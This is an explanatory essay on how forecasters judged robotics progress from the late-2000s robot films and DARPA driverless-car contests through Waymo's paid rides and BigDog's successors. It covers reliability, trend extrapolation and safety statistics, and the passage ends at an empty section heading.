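# Robotics progress in the late 2000s and how forecasters judge the speed of change in machine capabilities

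## Robots of the late 2000s and what people inferred from them

Between about 2004 and 2010, university laboratories and companies built robots that could do things robots had long failed at. Driverless cars crossed a desert in a race organised by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. BigDog, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, stayed upright on ice. One mobile robot found the wall sockets in an office and plugged itself in, and a fast mechanical hand could dribble a ball. The builders filmed much of this, and some viewers concluded that far more capable machines, perhaps cleverer than people, were only a few decades away.

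Whether they were justified in that conclusion is a question about forecasting as much as about robots. Forecasters can't directly measure how fast machines gain ability, so they have to choose something they can measure, estimate how fast it is changing and decide how far it still has to go. The robots of the late 2000s make a good test because people wrote down their conclusions, often with dates, and several of those dates have passed.

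### What people wrote at the time

The website Singularity Hub published lists of the best robots of 2008 and 2009. It is named after the singularity, which its editors defined as a future point at which humanity outgrows its biological limits and sets off an intelligence explosion (usually understood as a hypothetical rapid rise in machine capability caused by machines improving machines). The 2008 list, which Mind Hacks' *The cutting edge of robotics* (2009) recommended, included exoskeletons, a violin-playing humanoid and featherweight machines that flew by flapping their wings. For 2009, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Robots' Agility, Skills, Speed Rising Fast*, the editors reported breakthroughs in walking, automation and agility in robots "still lacking in adaptability and reasoning ability". They expected to wait several years for the artificial intelligence that would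 make robots truly remarkable. So even these enthusiasts saw skills such as walking improving faster than adaptability and reasoning, which mattered more.

Other lists were milder, or at least vaguer. Scientific American's *The Year in Robots*, looking back on 2007, placed the day when people could not live without robots at some unspecified later time. IEEE Spectrum's *Top 20 Robot Videos of 2010* called the year "an incredible time for robotics", although it ranked videos rather than the robots themselves.

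Bloggers drew broader conclusions from less evidence. Covert (2007), in *BigDog Robot Army*, took a film of BigDog as more proof that robots would soon be a major part of life, and recalled in the same post that scientists had once expected robots to be doing human tasks by 2007. Star Chamber's *botjunkie and bigdog* (2008) described the machine slipping on ice and recovering, and concluded that robots "really have turned the corner in the last few years". The astronomer Phil Plait was about equally unnerved and impressed, and called the progress amazing in *Our robot overlords* (Plait, 2008). Pruden (2008), in *Big Dog*, drew the broadest conclusion from a single film. He contrasted BigDog with older four-legged robots, which stumbled into walls, then turned to a logarithmic plot of technological and evolutionary trends, and concluded that a singularity "almost certainly will happen within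 my daughter's lifetime". He added that the more pressing question was whether BigDog could bring him a beer without spilling it, and for a forecaster that question was indeed more pressing.

*Robotics update 13* (2009), a post on the blog Advancing Technologies, showed some new household robots and invited readers to guess what the next ten years would bring. A forecast below the post predicted advanced molecular manufacturing by around 2025 and possibly the replacement of humanity by machines a decade or two later. The same forecast appeared word for word below the blog's post on the high-speed hand. The robots illustrated the forecast, but nothing in the posts shows that it was based on them.

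Newspapers also covered the subject. The McClatchy article *Robots are narrowing the gap with humans* (2009) opened with robots "gaining on us", and that July *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (Markoff, 2009) reported that computer scientists were debating limits on their own research. Some of the excitement came from headline writers. In *A Robot in Every Home*, Gates (2007) compared robotics with the personal computer industry of the mid-1970s, but wrote in his first paragraph that nobody could say when, or even if, the industry would reach critical mass. The headline of the Guardian's account, *Gates says day of the home-help robot is near* (Randerson, 2007), left out that uncertainty.

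These reactions are not a representative sample of opinion, since people who are unimpressed by a robot video seldom write a post about it. Opinions were more mixed where readers argued with one another. In the comments on Slashdot's *The Best Robots of 2008*, one reader thought robotics was where personal computers had been in about 1976, with navigation, machine learning and balance control coming together. Another thought the "lack of brain" would hold robots back indefinitely. A third complained that BigDog had already withstood kicks on snow and ice a year earlier, so its place on the 2008 list was little evidence of progress that year.

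### The record of earlier predictions

By 2008, forecasters had half a century of failed predictions about robots to look back on. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University and an optimist, acknowledged this that year in *Rise of the Robots*, an article in Scientific American. Experts in the 1950s, impressed by how well computers calculated, had expected robots to be cleaning floors and mowing lawns within a decade or two. Instead, he wrote, waves of researchers became discouraged and scores of start-ups went out of business.

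Using that record as evidence means taking the outside view, which is to judge a case by how similar past cases turned out, setting aside its own details. This requires an accurate account of the past cases, and the popular account is not quite accurate. Muehlhauser (2016), working for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, traced many of the old predictions to their sources. Some were as bold as their reputation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Others look different in context. Herbert Simon famously wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough physical work. In the most extravagant quotation,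 a 1970 magazine article quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denounced the article as soon as he saw it.

A 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists also shows that overconfidence was not universal. Only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% expected them to take more than 50 years. John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project, said in 1978 that domestic robots were "anywhere from five to 500 years away".

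One of Muehlhauser's cases resembles that of the robot films. The computer scientist Danny Hillis visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974, found it in a state of "explosive growth", and wondered whether general intelligence could be far off. He recalled that by the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the methods that had worked in simple demonstrations were failing on larger problems.

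The outside view was therefore a reason for caution in 2008, though it did not imply a particular date. It also rests on fewer independent cases than it seems to, because about 70% of the forecasts in the collection Muehlhauser examined came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

### A measure, a rate and a threshold

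To predict the machines of 2030 from the robots of 2008, a forecaster needs a measure of capability, a rate of change on that measure, and a threshold, the level at which they would say the predicted capability has arrived. A mistake in any of these makes the predicted date unreliable.

The newspaper article *Robots are narrowing the gap with humans* begins by attributing robots' gains to computer power that doubles roughly every two years. It then lists things robots can do, including peeling bananas, landing jumbo jets and playing the violin. Nothing in the article connects the rate at which computers improve to these abilities. It is quite possible for processors to double in speed while robots get only slightly better at peeling bananas.

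Market size is another measure of progress. Gates cited a forecast by the Japanese Robot Association that the personal robot industry would grow from about $5 billion a year to more than $50 billion by 2025. That is a doubling every five to six years, a little over a third of the rate for the computers.

Projecting such a rate forward is trend extrapolation: fitting a rate to past measurements and assuming it continues. For a quantity that grows by a constant factor, the usual way to state the rate is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. If a machine falls short of the threshold by a factor *G*, and the doubling time is *T*, then

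wait = *T* × log₂ *G*.

A thousandfold shortfall is about ten doublings. Moravec reported that computer power for a given price had doubled every two years before the 1980s, every 18 months during them, and every year in the 1990s. At those rates, closing the gap would take about 20, 15 or 10 years. Errors in the shortfall matter less, since a forecaster who underestimates *G* by a factor of two predicts the date only one doubling time too early. This tolerance for error is much of the method's appeal, but it holds only if growth stays exponential and the measure is the right one.

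People who watched the films had even less to go on. They could see that a machine that used to stumble no longer did, but they had no scale for measuring how much it had improved.

The experts in the McClatchy article were all looking at the same computers, but they disagreed about the threshold. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected robots to match human intelligence by 2029, and his test was whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, said matching human intelligence would take until at least 2050. Others said it would take centuries, if it happened at all. A person who wanted a robot to load the dishwasher had yet another threshold, and could not tell whether robots would reach it before or after Kurzweil's.

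### Demonstration and deployment

A demonstration is a robot doing a task under conditions its builders chose, often on film and usually with the failures left out. Deployment is regular paid or practical use under conditions the builders do not control. Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has stressed this difference for years. Brooks writes that graduate students in the laboratory do everything they can to help the robot succeed, because they want to show that a technique is plausible. According to Xconomy's *Rodney Brooks at NVCA* (2011), he told investors that Honda's celebrated humanoid was a "wind-up toy" that went wrong if its surroundings changed slightly.

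The two differ mostly in reliability, meaning how rarely a machine fails. Suppose a robot must get all ten steps of a chore right, and the steps succeed or fail independently. Its chance of finishing is then the per-step success rate raised to the tenth power.

| Success rate per step | Chore succeeds | Failed chores in 100 | At least one success in five takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 65 | 88% |
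| 99% | 90% | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 1 | over 99.9% |

The robot in the top row is useless in a home and the robot in the bottom row might find a buyer. Yet a film of either one succeeding looks the same. If the film is an honest single take, a success is only about 2.8 times as likely from the best robot as from the worst, which is weak evidence. If the builders could try five times and keep the best take, even that difference nearly vanishes. To be 95% confident that a robot finishes the chore at least 99% of the time, one would have to watch about 300 runs in a row without a failure. (Real steps are not independent, and a robot that notices a mistake and tries again does better than the table suggests. A film of one clean run does not show whether it can do that either.)

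Moravec found that customers wanted robots to run for at least six months without trouble. They routinely rejected robots that ran flawlessly for a month and then wedged themselves in corners or fell down stairs. Even the robot in the bottom row, doing its chore once a day, would fail about every hundred days. By his count, only 10,000 commercial mobile robots were at work in the world, and most of them followed wires under factory floors.

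Brooks has a rule of thumb that each further 9 of reliability, as from 99% to 99.9%, takes another ten years. It is a rough law based on his experience, so the number deserves little weight. But if it held for the steps of a chore, going from the top row to the bottom would take twenty years, and the film could look the same at the start and end of that period. Brooks also estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that getting from a new research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration takes ten to twenty years, and he blames many bad predictions on people who slip from one time scale to another.

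A video may also hide who is controlling the robot. Stanford researchers filmed a robot called PR1 doing housework. The robotics site Hizook pointed out that a person was operating it remotely throughout (teleoperation) and that the footage appeared to be greatly sped up. The video was fair evidence about the robot's arms and motors, but a viewer who did not know about the operator would naturally take it as evidence about the robot's judgement. Robohub's *Hizook on video ethics in robotics research* (2012) noted that such omissions create unrealistic expectations.

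### Moravec's paradox

Viewers could also misjudge the distance because they used a task's difficulty for people as a guide to its difficulty for machines. Moravec observed in 1988 that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easier for machines, and the reverse. Computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. Moravec's explanation for this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, was that natural selection had perfected seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so they now feel effortless. People do arithmetic badly because it was irrelevant to survival.

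Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that a skill's evolutionary age alone doesn't make it hard for machines to copy, since basic communication is old and computers exchange data far better than people do. The skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction throughout its history. Erdil adds that the paradox surprises us because people judge a task's difficulty by how much the best performers outdo the average, and nearly everyone walks and grasps well.

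The paradox means that the excitement about the robots on the 2008 and 2009 lists had some basis, because balancing on ice is harder than it looks. But the remaining household skills, such as telling an open door from a window (Gates's example), are also harder than they look, and viewers were likely to underestimate their difficulty. A humanlike body makes this worse. According to Brooks's first law of robotics, as Wladawsky-Berger (2024) relates it, a robot's appearance leads people to expect certain abilities, and they are disappointed when it lacks them.

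The paradox's reliability is disputed. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested it. Countless tasks are easy for both people and machines or hard for both, but researchers find these uninteresting. With those tasks excluded, the rest will show a reversal whether or not tasks in general do. He also objects to the reassuring inference that robotics will advance slowly because it is hard. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until around 2012, when deep learning, built on ideas mostly from the 1980s and run on graphics processors, sharply improved object recognition. A forecaster who cited the paradox in 2009 to predict slow progress in machine vision would have been wrong within about four years.

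## Driverless cars from the 2004 desert race to paid rides

Driverless cars are a good first test of whether forecasters can judge when robots will be useful by watching them improve, because the evidence included numbers. Between 2004 and 2007, DARPA ran three contests for cars with nobody inside. It chose the courses itself, gave each car one attempt on the day and published the failures, which people who made videos of robots seldom did.

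### The three contests

The first Grand Challenge, in March 2004, offered $1 million for the fastest car to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. DARPA picked 15 cars from 106 applications, and two withdrew before the start. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists where the other 13 stopped. One flipped over at its first right-angle turn, another got tangled in wire, and four never left the start area. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went farthest, covering 7.4 miles before it left the track and got stuck on a bank of earth.

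Nineteen months later, DARPA doubled the prize and tried again on a 132-mile course. This time five vehicles finished. Stanford's car, Stanley, won at an average of 19.1 miles an hour, and three others also finished within the ten-hour limit. The fifth, a huge truck called TerraMax, idled in the desert overnight and finished the next day. In its report to Congress, DARPA (2006) emphasized how quickly the vehicles had improved. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that DARPA's director, Tony Tether, compared the race to the Wright brothers' flight at Kitty Hawk.

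The Urban Challenge of November 2007 moved the cars to a mock city on a former air base in California. MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007) described the course as 60 miles of roads and parking lots, though the finalists drove about 52. They had to merge, park and take turns at junctions while sharing the roads with each other and fifty human-driven cars. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won, 19 minutes ahead of Stanford's car. Six cars finished, but three needed some human help, and The Engineer's *Boss wins the race* noted that two finished outside the six-hour limit.

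| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | about 52 miles of streets with traffic |
| Teams that applied | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Cars that started | 13 | 23 | 11 |
| Cars that finished | none | 5 | 6 |
| Best result | 7.4 miles | 6 h 53 min | just over 4 h |

The 2005 race gives some support for using videos as evidence. DARPA screened applicants partly by five-minute videos, scored 136 of them, and later found that the high-scoring teams tended to do better in the desert. However, its technical staff scored the videos against a list of criteria and only had to rank the teams, and a ranking doesn't show how far the best team is from a car that people can use.

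### What changed between the cars

In 2004 Carnegie Mellon's team put much of its effort into preparation. Urmson (2004) describes a map of about 50,000 square miles around the race corridor, which software and a group of human experts used to plan a safe route. Such a map is little help with a bush or a loose rock, and DARPA's list of breakdowns includes both.

Stanford concentrated on perception. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes how five lasers on the roof scanned the ground ahead, and the software marked an obstacle wherever two nearby readings differed too much in height. At first, an error of less than half a degree in the car's estimated tilt could make flat road look like a wall, and the software labelled 12.6% of drivable ground as obstacle. The error grew with the time between the two readings, so the team adjusted the test to account for that time. They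 then tuned the settings on recordings of a person driving, treating the ground under the wheels as safe. Together, these changes cut the share of drivable ground labelled as obstacle to 0.002%.

The lasers could scan only about 22 metres ahead, which limited the car to 25 miles an hour. To go faster, Stanley used a camera. The software learned the colour of ground that the lasers had just found to be flat, then looked for the same colour further ahead, relearning as the road changed. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera Stanley would have taken about 7 hours 5 minutes, which might have lost it the race. In the narrowest mountain pass, DARPA's route data also matched the real road so poorly that a car following it without sensing the road would probably have failed.

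The desert race had no traffic. When one car caught up with another, DARPA paused the slower one, and Stanley could not handle moving vehicles. Boss, which drove in traffic, needed to see in every direction. It had 17 sensors, the main one a spinning laser unit made by Velodyne. The company's founder had entered a vehicle with an earlier version of the unit in the 2005 race, but it stopped after 26 miles. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) describes how Boss's software tracked each nearby vehicle, predicted its path over the next few seconds and worked out whose turn it was at a junction. Most of this behaviour came from rules the engineers had written, not from learning.

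Boss also had a recovery procedure that tried gradually riskier manoeuvres until one worked. Boss used it 17 times in the final, about once every three miles. A bystander would not have noticed most of these recoveries, but twice Boss misclassified the road as blocked by traffic and made a needless U-turn.

### An extrapolation to 2013

A forecaster fitting a trend in October 2005 would have seen the best distance rise from 7.4 to 132 miles in 19 months. That is a factor of about 18, or 4.2 doublings at one every 4.6 months. American drivers cover roughly 100 million miles for each fatal crash. If the forecaster had used that distance as the threshold for matching human drivers, cars would have needed to improve by a further factor of 760,000, or 19.5 doublings. At the same rate, this would have taken seven and a half years, so the forecast would have been early 2013.

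Stanley stopped at 132 miles because the course ended there, so that figure shows only that it could drive at least that far. The usual way to handle a capped figure is to divide the total miles driven by all the cars by the number that failed. In 2004 the field drove about 29 miles and all 13 cars failed, or about 2.2 miles per failure. In 2005 it drove 1,112 miles with 18 failures, or about 62 miles per failure. Stanford's team also kept a better measure, the distance its car drove in testing between human interventions. This rose from about one mile in December 2004 to 20 miles by July 2005.

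| Measure | Earlier value | Later value | Doubling time | Reaches 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best car in the race | 7.4 miles | 132 miles | 4.6 months | early 2013 |
| Miles per failure, all cars | 2.2 miles | 62 miles | 3.9 months | mid-2012 |
| Stanley in testing, miles per intervention | 1 mile | 20 miles | 1.6 months | mid-2008 |

Correcting the flaw makes the forecast worse, because better measures of the same cars put the date even earlier. The most careful measure gives the least plausible date, so the arithmetic isn't the main problem.

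The main problem is that the distance a car completes on a course doesn't measure how far it can drive between fatal crashes. A car can fail by getting stuck on a rock without hurting anyone, and it can cross an empty desert while meeting few of the situations in which people die on the road. By the 2007 contest, the trend implied a run of about 5,700 miles, but the course was 52 miles long and half the finishers needed help. Measured by distance, the cars had gone backwards, although Boss could do a great deal that Stanley couldn't.

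The engineers avoided this mistake in print. DARPA wrote in 2006 that a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments "remains a challenge". Urmson and colleagues pointed out that the mock city had no pedestrians, traffic lights or bumper-to-bumper traffic, and that nobody yet knew how to validate such a complicated system. They still wrote that the question was no longer whether cars would become autonomous but when. Congress had been bolder in 2000, when it set the goal of making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The armed forces did not come close to meeting that goal.

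### From Google's project to paid rides

Google started a driverless-car project in 2009 and hired several people from the contests, including Sebastian Thrun of Stanford and Chris Urmson of Carnegie Mellon. One early goal was to complete ten routes of 100 miles each without a person touching the controls. The team met this goal in 2010, but it was still a demonstration, since the engineers could retry a route until the car completed it. In 2009 US roboticists wrote dated driving goals into a national roadmap. Over the next decade companies announced their own dates and missed most of them.

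| Who, and when | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people riding in driverless cars within five years | The first service open to the public began in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021 | Ford closed its driverless-car venture in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its unit, Cruise, first charged for driverless rides in 2022, and GM stopped funding the service in 2024 |
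| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla's first paid rides came in 2025, with an employee in the car |

Brin's date is partly defensible, because some members of the public were riding in Google's cars by 2017, but those cars usually had an employee behind the wheel. In October 2020 Waymo, as Google had renamed the project, opened driverless rides to the general public in suburbs of Phoenix, where the roads are wide and the weather is mostly dry.

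Paid rides grew slowly at first and then quickly. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026. It counts 15 Waymo markets; *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) had counted 14 in September. Bloomberg estimates cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) put the fleet at more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix. Motional, Tesla and the Amazon-owned Zoox are expanding too.

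Driverless cars are now in commercial deployment, though the business is still inefficient. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, with no passenger on board for nearly half the miles.

People also still help the cars, and a count of driverless miles doesn't show how much. When Waymo's software can't resolve a situation, it sends a question to a person in an operations centre, who answers it or suggests a path. The software still controls the steering and brakes. Kyle Vogt, then head of Cruise, said in 2023 that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time in complicated city traffic. In December 2025 a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked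 for confirmation first, and so many requests arrived at once that cars stood waiting in the streets.

### Why rare failures took most of the time

In 2007 a car could already drive itself through traffic for an afternoon, but the public could not hail a car with nobody at the wheel until 2020. Most of the technical work in between was on handling rare events.

Urmson recounts in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* that Boss once stopped for about a minute because its software mistook a cloud of dust for an obstacle. Another time, a two-millimetre gash in a wire cut all the car's electrical power. The team found the gash only because they ran long endurance tests, and without them it might first have caused a failure in the final. Boss covered some 1,900 miles in testing, so a fault that occurs once in a million miles would almost certainly not have appeared.

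A simplified model shows what this does to the rate of progress. Suppose a car has many faults, and that they are spread evenly across orders of magnitude: as many appear once every 1,000 to 10,000 miles as once every 10,000 to 100,000. Suppose too that engineers permanently fix each fault the first time it appears. Write *r* for how often a fault occurs per mile, and *c* for the number of faults in each band of the scale (a band being a factor of about 2.7). A fault is still there after *N* miles of testing with probability e^(−*rN*), so the failure rate that remains is

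∫ (*c*/*r*) × *r* × e^(−*rN*) d*r* = *c*/*N*.

The distance between failures is therefore *N*/*c*, so it grows only in proportion to the miles driven. Doubling that distance takes as many new miles as all the testing so far.

This explains why Stanley improved so fast. When a car fails every mile, an afternoon's drive exposes dozens of faults, and a team can double its total mileage in a week. Stanley had driven about 1,200 miles by the time it could go 132 without failing. At that ratio, a car that goes 100 million miles between failures would need about 900 million miles of testing. Google's cars had driven 300,000 miles by August 2012, a few months before the extrapolated date.

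Real engineering can require fewer or more test miles than the model implies. Engineers can simulate rare events and fix a whole class of faults after seeing one example, which reduces the miles needed. But new software introduces new faults, and a new city presents situations the old one lacked. Even so, the 2005 forecaster was implicitly assuming that test driving, or some substitute for it, would keep doubling every four or five months for over seven years.

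### How many miles prove a car safe

Showing that a driverless car is safe takes a lot of driving, on top of the driving needed to make it safe. If a car has fatal crashes at the human rate of one per 100 million miles, its chance of covering *N* miles without one is e^(−*N*/100 million). That chance falls to 5% at 300 million miles, so a company needs 300 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that its cars have a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers. One fatal crash raises the requirement to about 470 million miles, and two raise it to 630 million.

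El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives Waymo's total to the end of June 2026 as 271.3 million miles. That distance would fall just short even if the record were spotless, which it isn't. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Nobody blames the Waymo, but the human average includes crashes that were someone else's fault, so a fair count has to include this one.

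The distance required also depends on how much safer the car is than a human driver. If it has 20% fewer fatal crashes, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 14 billion miles, which would take Waymo 70 years at its current rate of 50 million miles a quarter. If it has 80% fewer, the test needs a little over 600 million miles, a total Waymo should pass in 2028.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a difference in injury rates can be detected sooner. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction was 95%. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had about 404. Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars had roughly 180 injury crashes, where over 1,000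 would be expected at the human rate. Chance can't explain a gap that large, so any remaining doubt must be about whether the two rates are comparable.

Some such doubt is reasonable, because Waymo chooses where its cars drive and publishes both its own record and the human benchmark. Drivers don't report every minor crash to the police, so anyone comparing the two has to estimate how many are missing. In 2024 the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo researchers made a partly independent check by comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. They found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than among human drivers. The study supports Waymo's figures but doesn't settle the matter, because Waymo staff co-wrote it and it covered a tenth of the present mileage. The evidence that the cars reduce injuries now looks strong to most people who don't start out hostile, and the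 cars probably reduce deaths too.

These results don't automatically apply to Waymo's rivals, because their cars run different software. A rival with only a few million miles of its own can show something about ordinary injuries but almost nothing about deaths. Waymo's past record also becomes somewhat less relevant to its own cars whenever it changes their software.

### Right in kind, late by about a decade

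The 2005 forecast was arguably right about what would happen. Cars now drive themselves in traffic, and on the streets where they operate they seem to injure fewer people than human drivers do. The forecast date was 2013, whereas paid rides were open to the public in 2020 and convincing injury statistics came a few years later, so the error is about a decade. Anyone who saw Sandstorm get stuck on a bank of earth in 2004 and concluded that driverless cars were a fantasy was more wrong than the forecaster.

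How far the forecast missed depends on the threshold. A public service in one dry suburb began seven years after the forecast date. The forecaster's own threshold was a statistical demonstration of fewer deaths, which is already more than 13 years late. No car can yet go wherever a competent human driver can, in any weather.

The forecast also deserves less credit than its date suggests. The forecaster used course miles in a formula that needed miles between fatal crashes, and the better measures available in 2005 would have given a date of 2012 or 2008. If the forecaster had waited for the Urban Challenge and added its 52 miles, the series would have had no upward trend to extend.

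The trend of 2005 implied a tenfold gain in reliability every 15 months, whereas Brooks's rule of thumb allows ten years for each. Stanley drove at least 132 miles without failing in 2005, and Waymo's cars in 2026 go about 1.5 million miles between injury crashes. By this rough measure, reliability rose about 10,000-fold in 21 years, or tenfold about every five years. The true interval is probably somewhat longer because many failures injure nobody, although city streets are also much harder to drive than an empty desert, which suggests a shorter one.

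## Legged robots from BigDog to the humanoid races of 2026

People could judge driverless cars by the distance they covered without a failure, which resembled what people wanted from the cars. For legged robots, they have mostly had films and, lately, race times. Films of BigDog convinced several bloggers in 2007 and 2008 that capable robots were close, and in August 2026 a two-legged robot ran 100 metres faster than any person ever has. The films and the sprint are good evidence that robots got better at balancing, but their implications for robots doing useful work are much less clear.

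### How BigDog kept its balance

Marc Raibert, the founder of Boston Dynamics, built hopping and running robots at Carnegie Mellon and MIT in the 1980s and 1990s. They balanced well, but hoses connected them to a hydraulic pump. BigDog carried its own engine and walked outdoors. Raibert, Blankespoor and colleagues describe it in *BigDog, the Rough-Terrain Quaduped Robot* as about a metre tall and weighing 109 kg, with a two-stroke engine that pumped oil to four hydraulic cylinders in each leg.

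BigDog's computer first had to estimate how the body was moving. Inertial sensors measured the body's tilt and acceleration, and joint sensors measured how the legs were bending. While a foot is on the ground, the way its leg bends shows how fast the body is passing over it. The computer could combine both kinds of measurement to work out how fast BigDog was drifting sideways, for example after a kick.

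The computer then chose where to put the next foot. Raibert's earlier robots had done this by symmetry, and BigDog used many of the same ideas. If a robot moves at speed *v* and a foot stays down for time *T*, the body travels a distance *vT* during the step. A foot that lands *vT*/2 ahead of the hip is under the middle of that path, so the body slows as it approaches the foot and speeds up equally as it leaves. To change speed, the robot shifts the foot away from this neutral point:

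foot position = *vT*/2 + *k*(*v* − *w*),

where *w* is the desired speed and *k* sets how strongly to correct. The same rule works sideways. Suppose a kick sends the body drifting left at one metre per second, and each foot stays down for 0.3 seconds. A foot placed 15 cm to the left merely keeps the drift constant, so the robot has to step further left than that to stop it.

Finally, the legs had to push with the right force. Valves adjusted the flow of oil to each cylinder based on sensor readings of the joint's position and force. The controller shared the weight among the legs as equally as it could and aimed each leg's push towards its hip, which reduced the strain on the joints. If a foot hit a rock, the joint sensors detected the contact, so the controller could adjust the body's height and lean without cameras.

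Engineers wrote these rules by hand and tried them on a simulated BigDog before the real one. BigDog's recovery from a slip on ice greatly impressed viewers. Raibert said in Machine Design's *Pet projects go robotic* that the team had driven it onto black ice by mistake and had not expected it to recover so well. An unplanned test is better evidence than a staged one, although the company still chose to show a success.

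### What BigDog could do, and what Raibert planned next

BigDog trotted at about 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, and briefly exceeded 3.1 metres per second while bounding in the laboratory. It climbed a 35-degree slope of loose material with its front legs reversed for the experiment. It carried 154 kg (340 pounds) on flat ground, but a 50 kg load was more typical. Scientific American's *Military robot dog cannot be knocked down* listed the speed, the 340 pounds and the slope in one sentence, so a reader could easily think the robot carried that load uphill.

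These figures had barely changed in two years. *BigDog* (Playter, Buehler and Raibert, 2006) had already reported 35-degree slopes, a trot of 1.8 metres per second and loads of over 50 kg. Endurance improved much more. Raibert recalled the team's delight when the robot first walked for 19 minutes. The later paper reports a 10 km hike lasting two and a half hours, and by about 2010 Raibert was claiming more than eight hours. This progress mattered more to anyone who wanted a pack animal, but a short film shows almost none of it.

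A person usually steered BigDog by radio. Wooden, Malchano and colleagues later added a laser scanner and stereo cameras to let it find its own way around trees (*Autonomous Navigation for BigDog*). Raibert's team planned to make the next version stronger, quieter, more autonomous and able to get up after a fall. The company was also developing PETMAN, a two-legged robot that reused BigDog's leg designs, and a larger pack robot called LS3. In 2010 DARPA agreed to pay $32 million for LS3, which was to carry 400 pounds for 20 miles and follow a leader without anyone steering it.

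### Why the Marines shelved the robot mule

The US Marine Corps tried LS3 on patrols during a large exercise in 2014 but did not adopt it. *Marine Corps shelves futuristic robo mule due to noise concerns* (Seck, 2015) reports that the engine sounded like a lawnmower and would have given away the Marines' position. Nobody had a clear plan for repairing the robot in the field or using it on a normal patrol. The team then built Spot, a smaller electric robot, which was quiet but could carry only about 40 pounds and needed a person to control it throughout. Both robots were in storage by December 2015.

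Balance was not among the reasons. Raibert's team had listed noise as a problem years earlier, writing that BigDog sounded like a motorcycle, and the noise was audible in the film. The Scientific American writer joked about the sound but, like most viewers, was more interested in the footwork.

Legged robots eventually found buyers. In 2020, Boston Dynamics began selling a later version of Spot, largely for inspecting industrial sites, where running quietly and carrying heavy loads matter less than in combat.

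### The falls of 2015

DARPA's next big robotics contest simulated a disaster site. At the Robotics Challenge finals in June 2015, each of the 23 teams had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a car, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. The robots carried their own power, and DARPA deliberately degraded their radio links.

Most of the humanoids at the DARPA Robotics Challenge fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again, according to *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues. One fell while getting out of a car and leaked hydraulic fluid, IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports. The winning team, from the Korean university KAIST, used a robot that could roll on wheels as well as walk.

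Atkeson and colleagues, who had entered a robot that did not fall, collected the teams' own explanations of what went wrong. They found that all of the top six teams had made serious operator errors, and that no robot had fallen because it was moving too fast. One robot's estimate of the ground's height was off by 4 cm, and another team had trouble because a drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. The Atlas humanoids, which Boston Dynamics built and several teams used, broke down every few hours or, at best, every few days.

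They concluded that roboticists had worked too much on recovering from pushes and too little on robots' own mistakes. In the BigDog films, the robot stays up after a man kicks it. That kind of recovery is hard, but robots at the Challenge mostly fell for other reasons.

Films of the falls were also misleading, because they were as selective as films of successes. IEEE Spectrum's compilation drew 1.4 million views in a month, and many viewers presumably decided that robots were hopeless. According to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*, 10 of the 23 teams earned more than half the available points, compared with 3 of 16 at the easier trials in 2013.

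### Training controllers in simulation

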